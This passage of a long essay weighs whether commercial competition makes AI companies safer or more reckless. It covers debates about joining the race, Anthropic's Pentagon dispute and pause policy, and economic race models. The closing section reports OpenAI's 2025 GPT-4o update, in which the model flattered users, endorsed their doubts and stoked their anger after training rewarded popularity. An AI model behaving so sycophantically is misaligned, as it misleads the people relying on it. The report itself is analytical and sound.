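An example with numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose Plan A has a 20% chance of happening, and humanity survives if it does. If Plan C would otherwise succeed 75% of the time, the overall chance of survival is 20% + 80% × 75%, or 80%. Now suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of Plan A to 25%. The resignations are worthwhile only if Plan C's chance of success stays above about 73%, so a drop of two percentage points would outweigh the benefit. But for a pessimist who gives Plan C only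 a 10% chance, the resignations would be worthwhile even if they cut that chance to just over 4%.

Much of the dispute therefore comes from different estimates of how hard alignment is. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed at least 90% of the time. He based the second figure on a judgement that the risk in such a favourable world would be a little less than half his overall estimate. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

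thezvi agrees with Alexander that we should prepare for Plan A to fail, but doubts that resignations hurt Plan C much. A few departures might make the remaining managers more careful, for example, since they don't want to lose more staff. And nobody has to choose between extreme versions of the two plans.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which one frontier company stops training more capable models and moves its staff to alignment and product work. If its rivals don't follow, it resumes training. The company would give up some of its lead but keep its researchers, customers and influence.

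Alexander might answer that a company could more easily promise to pause on the condition that the others do too. Irving disagrees, because each company would then have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had met that condition, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and let others see what it has done. Irving's plan to pause first still requires a rival to respond before the company loses patience, but it avoids Alexander's main objection, that stopping alone means giving up for good.

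### Several companies with the same plan

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects to Plan C by appealing to Alexander's own earlier essays. He writes that Alexander has been one of his heroes since he was a teenager. In those essays, Alexander urged people to choose methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest debate is one such method, because true claims are easier to support with evidence, whereas violence works equally well whether or not the people using it are right.

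In Plan C, as Buterin describes it, the safety-minded companies first widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then concentrate on aligning one system, which they release at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. Buterin thinks this plan differs in tone from the openly nationalistic case for American dominance but is nearly the same, since in both cases people who believe they are the good guys try to get the most powerful technology first.

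A less careful company could follow the first step as well as a careful one, and every company can call itself careful. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin argues that if several companies adopt the plan, each could treat faster development or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat, even if all of them claimed to be protecting the public. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his conclusion that this could lead to confrontation and an arms race.

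Distrust alone can produce this result. Take two companies, each of which would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it rushed and 10% if it spent another six months on safety. Each believes that its rival's system would carry a risk of 25%. If *p* is the chance that the rival finishes first during those six months, a company that waits expects a risk of

(1 − *p*) × 10% + *p* × 25%

This is less than 15% only if *p* is below one third. If the company trusts its rival even less and puts the rival's risk at 40%, *p* has to be below one sixth. Both companies may therefore rush to keep the world safe from each other. If they are in fact equally careful, rushing has needlessly raised the risk from 10% to 15%.

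The history of the industry supports Buterin's view, since distrust of existing AI companies has so far led worried people to start new ones. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI as another alternative.

Alexander answered that his first choice is a pause agreed by governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but doesn't think the better side should then surrender. In his reply, excerpted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he compares SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

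Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what makes AI different. In one of his own, a Mexican drug cartel plans to overthrow the government, and a second group arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that defeated the cartel would still arrest the second group. In another, a social network is so addictive that people are dying, and somebody builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe after everyone has joined.

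Whose comparisons are better depends on whether a developer's good intentions make the technology safer. Ukraine's weapons protect Ukraine because its soldiers choose where to aim them. If a careful company can control superintelligence and a careless one can't, AI is somewhat like those weapons, and it matters a great deal who builds it first. If nobody yet knows how to control it, a company's good intentions help only if it uses its lead to learn how. Alexander's case for Plan C therefore relies on a lead of months being long enough to do that, which Habryka doubts.

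Even a company that aligned its AI would have enormous power over everyone else. Buterin doubts that people abroad would get a fair share of the benefits, because the large companies' redistribution plans focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. He prefers to spread defensive tools widely, in keeping with d/acc, and sympathises with companies that publish their models. He also suggests storing parts of a model's weights in different countries so that no single organisation would control the full set. Workers who think frontier AI is too dangerous could do as Coxon did, leave quietly, or work only on projects that clearly benefit society.

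These suggestions don't fully answer Alexander. Splitting up one model doesn't stop a rival from keeping theirs whole, and publishing powerful models makes it harder for anyone to pause later. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his views, and that anyone with more is "totally crazy".

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The argument for taking part depends on Anthropic keeping its principles when doing so hurts its business. The most public test of this came in early 2026, when the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight.

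The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of what Anthropic was then earning in a year. The Pentagon's threats were much more serious. It could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, or label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant mainly for companies with links to foreign enemies. The label could stop military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which handle many of Anthropic's sales, are all military contractors.

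Anthropic still refused. At the end of February the Pentagon applied the label, and President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, claiming the government was punishing it for protected speech, as thezvi describes in *AI #159*. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, was openly sceptical of the government's case, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. In late March she issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her while the case continued. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

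The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt sales much. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue was $9 billion at the start of the year, $19 billion at the end of February and $30 billion in early April, according to thezvi's *AI #163*. On these figures, revenue grew about 45% a month both before and after the government's ban. Some customers may have admired Anthropic's stand and others may have avoided the company over it, but most were probably buying Claude because it was good at writing software.

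This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will risk a large loss for a principle, since its managers couldn't know in February that sales would keep growing so quickly. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic can resist pressure to make money, because the threat came from a government rather than from investors or customers. The limits were also modest. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's best-known AI project, said no current language model belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

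The dispute also tested whether rivals would follow Anthropic. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), so it could hope to find a more willing supplier. Hundreds of employees at the two companies signed an open letter asking their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same two uses (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

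OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It agreed to all lawful uses, though it said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that the wording would prevent either, and thezvi reports that confidence in OpenAI fell. The race to the top worked to some extent, because OpenAI felt it had to claim the same limits as Anthropic. But the Pentagon got a supplier on terms that Anthropic had refused.

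### Dropping the commitment to pause

During the same week in February, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In the new version, it gave up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risks are acceptable.

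Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic kept a narrower promise, to consider delaying if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

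The reason has some merit, and it closely resembles Alexander's objection to SURA. If a pause would only move customers and researchers to a more reckless company, keeping the promise could do harm. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Either Anthropic expected them to copy its policy and had learned by 2026 that they would not copy the most expensive part, or it never expected this and should have foreseen the problem.

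The change is strong evidence for the critics' claim that competition alters Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic failed to persuade its rivals to promise a pause, and it moved towards their position. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. When several companies each make their caution depend on the least careful of them, promises to pause lose most of their value.

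Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by listing sacrifices it has made, including supporting SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and blocking questions about biology so aggressively that some legitimate users suffer. He also mentions the delayed release of Claude Mythos, a model that found serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic first gave it to cybersecurity companies so they could fix the flaws. thezvi agrees that these sacrifices were substantial, but thinks outside considerations partly forced several of them. For instance, a general release of Mythos could have caused chaos, and Anthropic would have been blamed.

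### Six weeks of delay

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed training on its own. Amodei announced in his November 30 essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model acquires its basic abilities from a huge dataset. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if security hadn't improved enough by January.

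UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal. This resembles the pause Irving recommends, although Amodei didn't make it depend on what rivals did.

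Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after selling shares to the public, when managers usually try to avoid alarming investors, so it took a real commercial risk. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

That is only 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A delay at one company needn't delay the whole field, since its competitors keep working. Anthropic's smaller experiments also continued, and their results can improve the eventual training run. Amodei acknowledges that this work will make up for some of the lost time.

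Even if the estimate is right, the delay could be useful. Six weeks of work by more than a hundred extra engineers could make Anthropic's next model considerably safer, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon. But this would provide hardly any of the extra time that some people think we need to solve alignment. Eli Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

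### Imitation or the same outside pressure

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety policies like Anthropic's. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three policies linked stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, which makes it likely that Anthropic influenced the other two companies.

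But governments were asking for such policies at the same time. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety practices. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. Other companies may have modelled their policies on Anthropic's but adopted them in large part because governments asked for them.

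We could separate the two explanations by finding a practice that rivals adopted without outside demand, or one that Anthropic dropped and its rivals kept. The cases from 2026 don't provide a clean example. A few hours after Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. This could have been a response to Anthropic, but both companies had lost prominent staff over safety, as Fortune notes, and both expected new laws. A company also gives up far less by proposing future limits than by delaying training.

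*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require them. Companies that expect a rule often adopt a mild version early, so here too the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was copying.

Rivals seem readiest to copy practices that require little sacrifice or that customers, employees and governments already want. There is little sign that they copy practices that would weaken their position in the race. Amodei's recruiting story fits this pattern. A company can publish a policy to attract a talented researcher, but it would be unlikely to postpone a model worth billions of dollars for the same reason. thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

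Amodei no longer relies on example alone. UA.News quotes him as saying that the only way to get widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law". If he is right, the effect of Anthropic's success depends more on which laws it uses its influence to support than on what its competitors imitate. Anthropic supported California's transparency law, but it also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Calvin thought the bill would have made it far too hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system, including one of Anthropic's own.

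## Whether competition makes companies invest more or less in safety

Anthropic hopes for a race to the top, in which competition spreads good safety practices, while its critics expect competition to erode them. Economic theory can support either view. In one well-known model, developers racing to finish first cut their precautions until a disaster becomes likely. In a newer one, companies that compete for customers spend more on safety than they would if they colluded. Their results differ partly because the models make different assumptions about what safety costs and who pays for accidents. The newer model is also about companies that buy AI rather than build it.

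### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk to everybody depends only on the winner's level of safety.

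A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a higher µ means that skill matters more compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score. This rarely changes who wins if µ is 10, but it nearly always can if µ is 0.1.

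Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose neither knows how capable either of them is. This can happen because a team may know its own resources and staff but not how hard the problem is. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8, so this adds about 0.008 to its expected payoff. But its AI also becomes 0.01 more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have an incentive to cut safety.

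Both teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost. In general this happens at

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *s* is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team still wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. It would have been 0.5 if both had taken every precaution. Neither team gets ahead, because their cuts cancel out.

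The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe, but it dreads a rival's victory just as much. More teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

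Knowing more about capabilities also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 sets its safety at 0.2. When everyone's capability is public, the leader considers only the runner-up and sets its safety equal to its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

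Companies can have "enmity" in this sense even if they care only about money. If the winner takes the whole market, the loser earns nothing, just as it would after a disaster that destroyed it, so *e* is 1. If the runner-up earns half as much as the winner, *e* is 0.5, and in the two-team case without any knowledge the risk disappears. In this model, the split of market rewards matters as much as whether the managers like each other.

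### Rivals who can respond

Teams in this race choose their precautions once and can't react to one another, whereas real companies watch their competitors for years. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for reactions and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about knowledge. In its model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

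Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. The firm would then prefer to stop, as long as its rival did too. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither continues past this point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to carry on alone. But if each firm learns very slowly that the other has stopped, the firm that stopped could fall far behind before its rival responded, and racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

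Firms also need some trust in each other to avoid disaster. If each thinks its rival is probably a company that would never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that care only about profit hold back until safety research catches up. Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a large lead with unreleased models before its rival finds out.

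There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The first finding fits the race model's prediction that weak teams take more risks. The experiment is weak evidence about AI companies because their managers must also consider regulators, lawsuits and their staff.

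### Competing for customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a more ordinary kind of competition, in which one provider sells access to a language model to *m* firms that compete for customers. For example, several travel agencies might use the model to answer customers' questions. If the model gives an agency's customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, that agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty. Each agency therefore wants a safer model, and will pay the provider for one or make its own improvements to the model.

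The companies act in four stages:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, measured by the number of training examples, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how many safety examples of its own to add, *k*.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

At each stage the companies anticipate what will happen later. A firm's cost of producing one unit, before the provider's fee, is

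*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* determines how much imperfect training adds to it, and β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own customers. If ρ is 0.5, 900 of the provider's examples are as useful as 30 of the agency's.

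Each firm then invests

*k* = max(0, *K* − *n*^ρ), where *K* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

*K* is the firm's target level of safety, λ is the cost of each of its own examples, and *A* is how much profit it loses when its unit cost rises. The firm makes up the difference between its target and what the provider has already done. If the target is 100 and the provider's work is worth 30, the firm adds 70.

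Suppose there are three firms, β is 1, and the substitutability of their products is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (the products don't compete at all) to 1 (they are identical). *A* is then 1.11, measured in units of one firm's sales. The firms would have to act as if *A* were 0.67 to maximise the industry's total profit, and as if it were 1.33 to maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is industry profit plus the benefit customers get from their purchases.

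When β is 1, the target is proportional to the square root of *A*. The firms' target is therefore 29% above the level that maximises industry profit (√(1.11/0.67) ≈ 1.29) and 9% below the level that maximises market welfare (√(1.11/1.33) ≈ 0.91).

Firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can charge less and take customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer moves from one firm to another, so a cartel would spend less on safety. But firms also ignore the benefit that customers get from lower prices. With three firms, this neglected benefit outweighs the effect of competing for rivals' customers, and firms invest too little for market welfare. With eight or more firms and the same substitutability, they invest too much.

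In this model, competition raises safety spending compared with collusion among the same firms, but adding competitors doesn't necessarily increase safety. If six firms share the market instead of three, each firm's target falls by about 16%, because each sells less and has less to gain from reducing the cost of a sale.

### Why the provider does too little

The provider's safety training helps every firm, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If the two sides have equal bargaining power (0.5 on Tsoy's scale), it receives half. If firms also pay a subscription, ρ is 0.5, and the firms still do some safety work of their own, the provider invests a quarter of the optimal amount, because its share enters the formula as 0.5^(1/(1−ρ)), or 0.5². Charging by the token instead discourages firms from using the model, and reduces the provider's investment to about a fifth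 of the optimum in the three-firm case.

This doesn't make the final products less safe, since the firms make up the difference, but it makes safety more expensive. Suppose there are three firms, each with a target of 100, and that examples cost $40 each for a firm to collect and $1 each for the provider. The cheapest arrangement is for the provider to collect 3,600 examples, which are worth 60 to each firm, and for each firm to collect 40 of its own. This costs about $8,400 in total. Instead, the provider collects 900 examples, worth 30 to each firm, and each firm collects 70, for a total of about $9,300. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to collect more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

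The provider does a larger share of the safety training as the number of firms grows, because one set of examples serves all of them. If there are enough firms, the provider does all of it. If it then invests too little, no firm makes up the difference and the products become less safe.

### Standards, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the firms' products has no effect if it is below the level they would choose anyway. A stricter standard makes the firms invest more in safety and never makes the provider invest less. In the three-firm case, a standard up to about 10% above the firms' own target would increase market welfare. A higher standard may reduce welfare, and a very strict one could make firms give up using AI.

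Regulators could instead require the provider to do more safety training. As long as the firms still do some themselves, they cut theirs by as much as the provider adds. In the example with a target of 100, the provider would have to collect more than 10,000 examples before the products became any safer. A moderate requirement is still useful because it moves the work to the company that can do it more cheaply. If the requirement is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

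Larger fines for accidents raise *b*. When β is 1, doubling *b* raises the firms' target by 41%, but it also lowers profits and may slow the adoption of AI. A subsidy that halves the cost of safety examples raises the target by the same 41% and increases profits, but taxpayers pay for it. If the provider is doing all the safety work, the subsidy works only if it goes to the provider.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the government moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, neither safety nor anybody's profits change, because the provider adds the cost to its fees. New liability increases investment when training can prevent most accidents, but when most are unavoidable, it mainly makes AI less profitable, which gives everyone less reason to invest.

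These results depend on details that are hard to check. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, weak safety rules lowered investment in safety. Tsoy uses a different formula for the cost of safety, adds competition between firms, and finds no such effect. Both results assume better enforcement than any regulator could promise, and Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly.

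### Harms outside the market model

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers frequent, fairly small errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. It would be a mistake to use the model to predict how much a company will spend to prevent a disaster, particularly one that would cost more than the company is worth.

Market welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. If a traveller misses a flight because of a chatbot's bad advice and gets no compensation, the loss doesn't count. The firms' 9% shortfall therefore doesn't measure how far they fall short of what is best for society. Counting this harm could raise or lower the best level of safety. Safer models do less harm per use, but they also make the product cheaper, so people use it more. Some accidents happen however good the training is, so more use can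 mean more harm. The economic model doesn't include harm to people who aren't customers at all.

A more important limitation for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic is that the competitors in Tsoy's model are the firms that buy AI. When Tsoy adds rival providers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same, provided that switching is costly enough that providers still make some profit. The model therefore gives no reason to think that competition between frontier AI companies makes them more careful. Safety work also never delays a product in this model, whereas delay is its only drawback in the race model.

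### When companies gain by cooperating

If racing leaves every company worse off, the companies have a selfish reason to agree on higher standards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, discuss this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that AI companies have the same kinds of incentives to make safe products as other companies, but that these incentives are weaker for AI companies.

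They ask why drug companies, which also gain by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for more of their failures. AI companies could face similar pressure, but in 2019 few rules were specific to AI, and buyers had no good way to judge a neural network.

Askell and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two companies that can each be careful or careless. Let *a* be a company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If *p* is the probability that the other company will be careful, being careful pays when

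*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. A company should then be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to do the same. Changing one payoff at a time changes how much trust it needs:

| Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Both careful: 12 instead of 10 | 50% |
| Alone in being careful: 2 instead of 0 | 50% |
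| Alone in being careless: 6 instead of 8 | 50% |
| Both careless: 1 instead of 4 | 33% |
| Alone in being careless: 12 instead of 8 | No amount is enough |

Cooperation therefore becomes easier when companies trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or suffer more when everyone is careless. The last condition is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that greater danger can make profit-seeking firms slow down.

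Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Companies and others can correct false beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks can be ignored, and companies can do safety research together. Developers can also open more of their work to outside scrutiny, preferably in small steps so that nobody risks much at once. Governments, customers and the industry itself can reward high standards, for instance by giving careful companies early access to new computing hardware.

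Voluntary schemes seem to work better when some authority backs them. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally rate the American nuclear industry's system of inspections above the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This may be because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties.

Cooperation between companies isn't always good for the public. A price war leaves every company in it worse off, but customers benefit, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. AI companies would need to cooperate on safety while still competing on price and quality.

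Recent statements suggest that trust is a large part of the problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. If they meant it, their payoffs resemble the first row of the table, where enough trust would lead to cooperation. But they may not have meant it, since company leaders give up nothing by supporting a pause that nobody expects to happen.

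### Who bears the harm

Tsoy's model fits best when the company that could prevent an accident also pays for it or loses customers over it, as with a coding assistant that deletes files. When outsiders bear most of the harm, firms in the same market aim for too little safety. With β equal to 1, firms that pay for a quarter of the damage their accidents cause set a safety target half as high as they would if they paid for all of it. In the three-firm case, competition raised the target by 29% compared with collusion, far less than the doubling needed to make up for this.

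In Armstrong's race model, a disaster would hurt the winning team along with everyone else. The team still takes too much risk because it weighs the prize against its own loss and ignores the harm to the other teams and the public.

### Whether buyers can see safety

Firms in Tsoy's model know exactly how much each extra training example will reduce their costs. A real travel agency may not know whether its provider used 900 safety examples or 3,600, and it won't pay more for a difference it can't detect. The provider would then have less reason to invest in safety than the model predicts.

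Buyers can learn about common faults from experience. If an agency's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day and gets 1% of them badly wrong, the agency will have ten angry customers a day. But if the chatbot does something disastrous in one conversation in a million, the agency will wait nearly three years on average to see it. Companies therefore have good reason to compete on common faults and much less to compete on rare ones, even when the rare ones do more harm in total.

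Rivals also need to see what each other is doing to slow down together. Better information about a competitor's capabilities increases the danger in Armstrong's single contest, but it helps the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis hold back if it arrives fast enough for them to respond. Frontier companies are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case because they release new models repeatedly and watch each other constantly. They might be closer to Armstrong's if one of them expected the next model to decide who wins the race.

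### How far the winner takes all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the size of the winner's advantage matters. In the model, three labs each choose how quickly to move from AI systems that automate programming to systems that surpass human experts in every field. In the main case, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize against a given rival by 2.5. The labs take 18 months to get there and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

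The more useful results show how the risk changes:

| Change to the main case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Head start matters twice as much | 81% |
| Head start matters half as much | 49% |
| Head start doesn't matter | 12% |
| Two labs instead of three | 53% |
| One lab slows down alone | 57% |
| All labs follow the pace that is best for them jointly | 6% |

Most of the danger disappears when being first brings no commercial advantage, even though the labs still compete and ignore the harm they do to each other. Removing that advantage closes 91% of the gap between racing and the joint pace. The figure falls to 69% if AI is less dangerous to begin with, with a 25% chance of catastrophe in the main case.

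Gan also finds that labs offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. If all three raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because each lab would also put more into making its models more capable.

No single company currently looks likely to take over the market for AI models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, examines usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to many companies' models. The largest supplier had 19% of usage, and no other reached 16%. This is only one platform, and its customers can probably switch suppliers more easily than most. Still, if several companies can make good profits from similar models, a company that comes second loses much less than it would in the most alarming versions of the race model.

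The first company to develop a technology often has no lasting advantage, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, because later ones can copy its research and avoid its mistakes. But some companies may expect a future lead in AI to grow until nobody can catch up, as Buterin fears. A company that expects this will race to build the next model even while its current products compete in an ordinary market. It could then spend heavily on making its chatbot reliable for customers and still cut short the safety tests on a much more dangerous system.

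## What commercial pressure has done to AI products and safety work

It is hard to tell from companies' conduct whether commercial pressure makes them careless, because a mistake made in a hurry for money can look like an honest one. The most informative cases are ones where people inside a company knew about a problem, had a choice, and left some evidence of their reasons. Most of these cases come from OpenAI, which has a huge number of users and has attracted many lawsuits and leaks, so they are a poor guide to how the average company behaves.

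### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised people's ideas extravagantly, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

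OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to the way the company combined its reward signals, the scores used in training. Engineers had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if quality makes up 80% of the total, but loses by 7.5 to 6.5 if the two signals count equally. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

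The updated model did well in standard tests, and users liked it in an A/B test, where a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

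For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version of ChatGPT every day. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team's concerns never reached the formal review, but the employees' account makes the release look less like an oversight.

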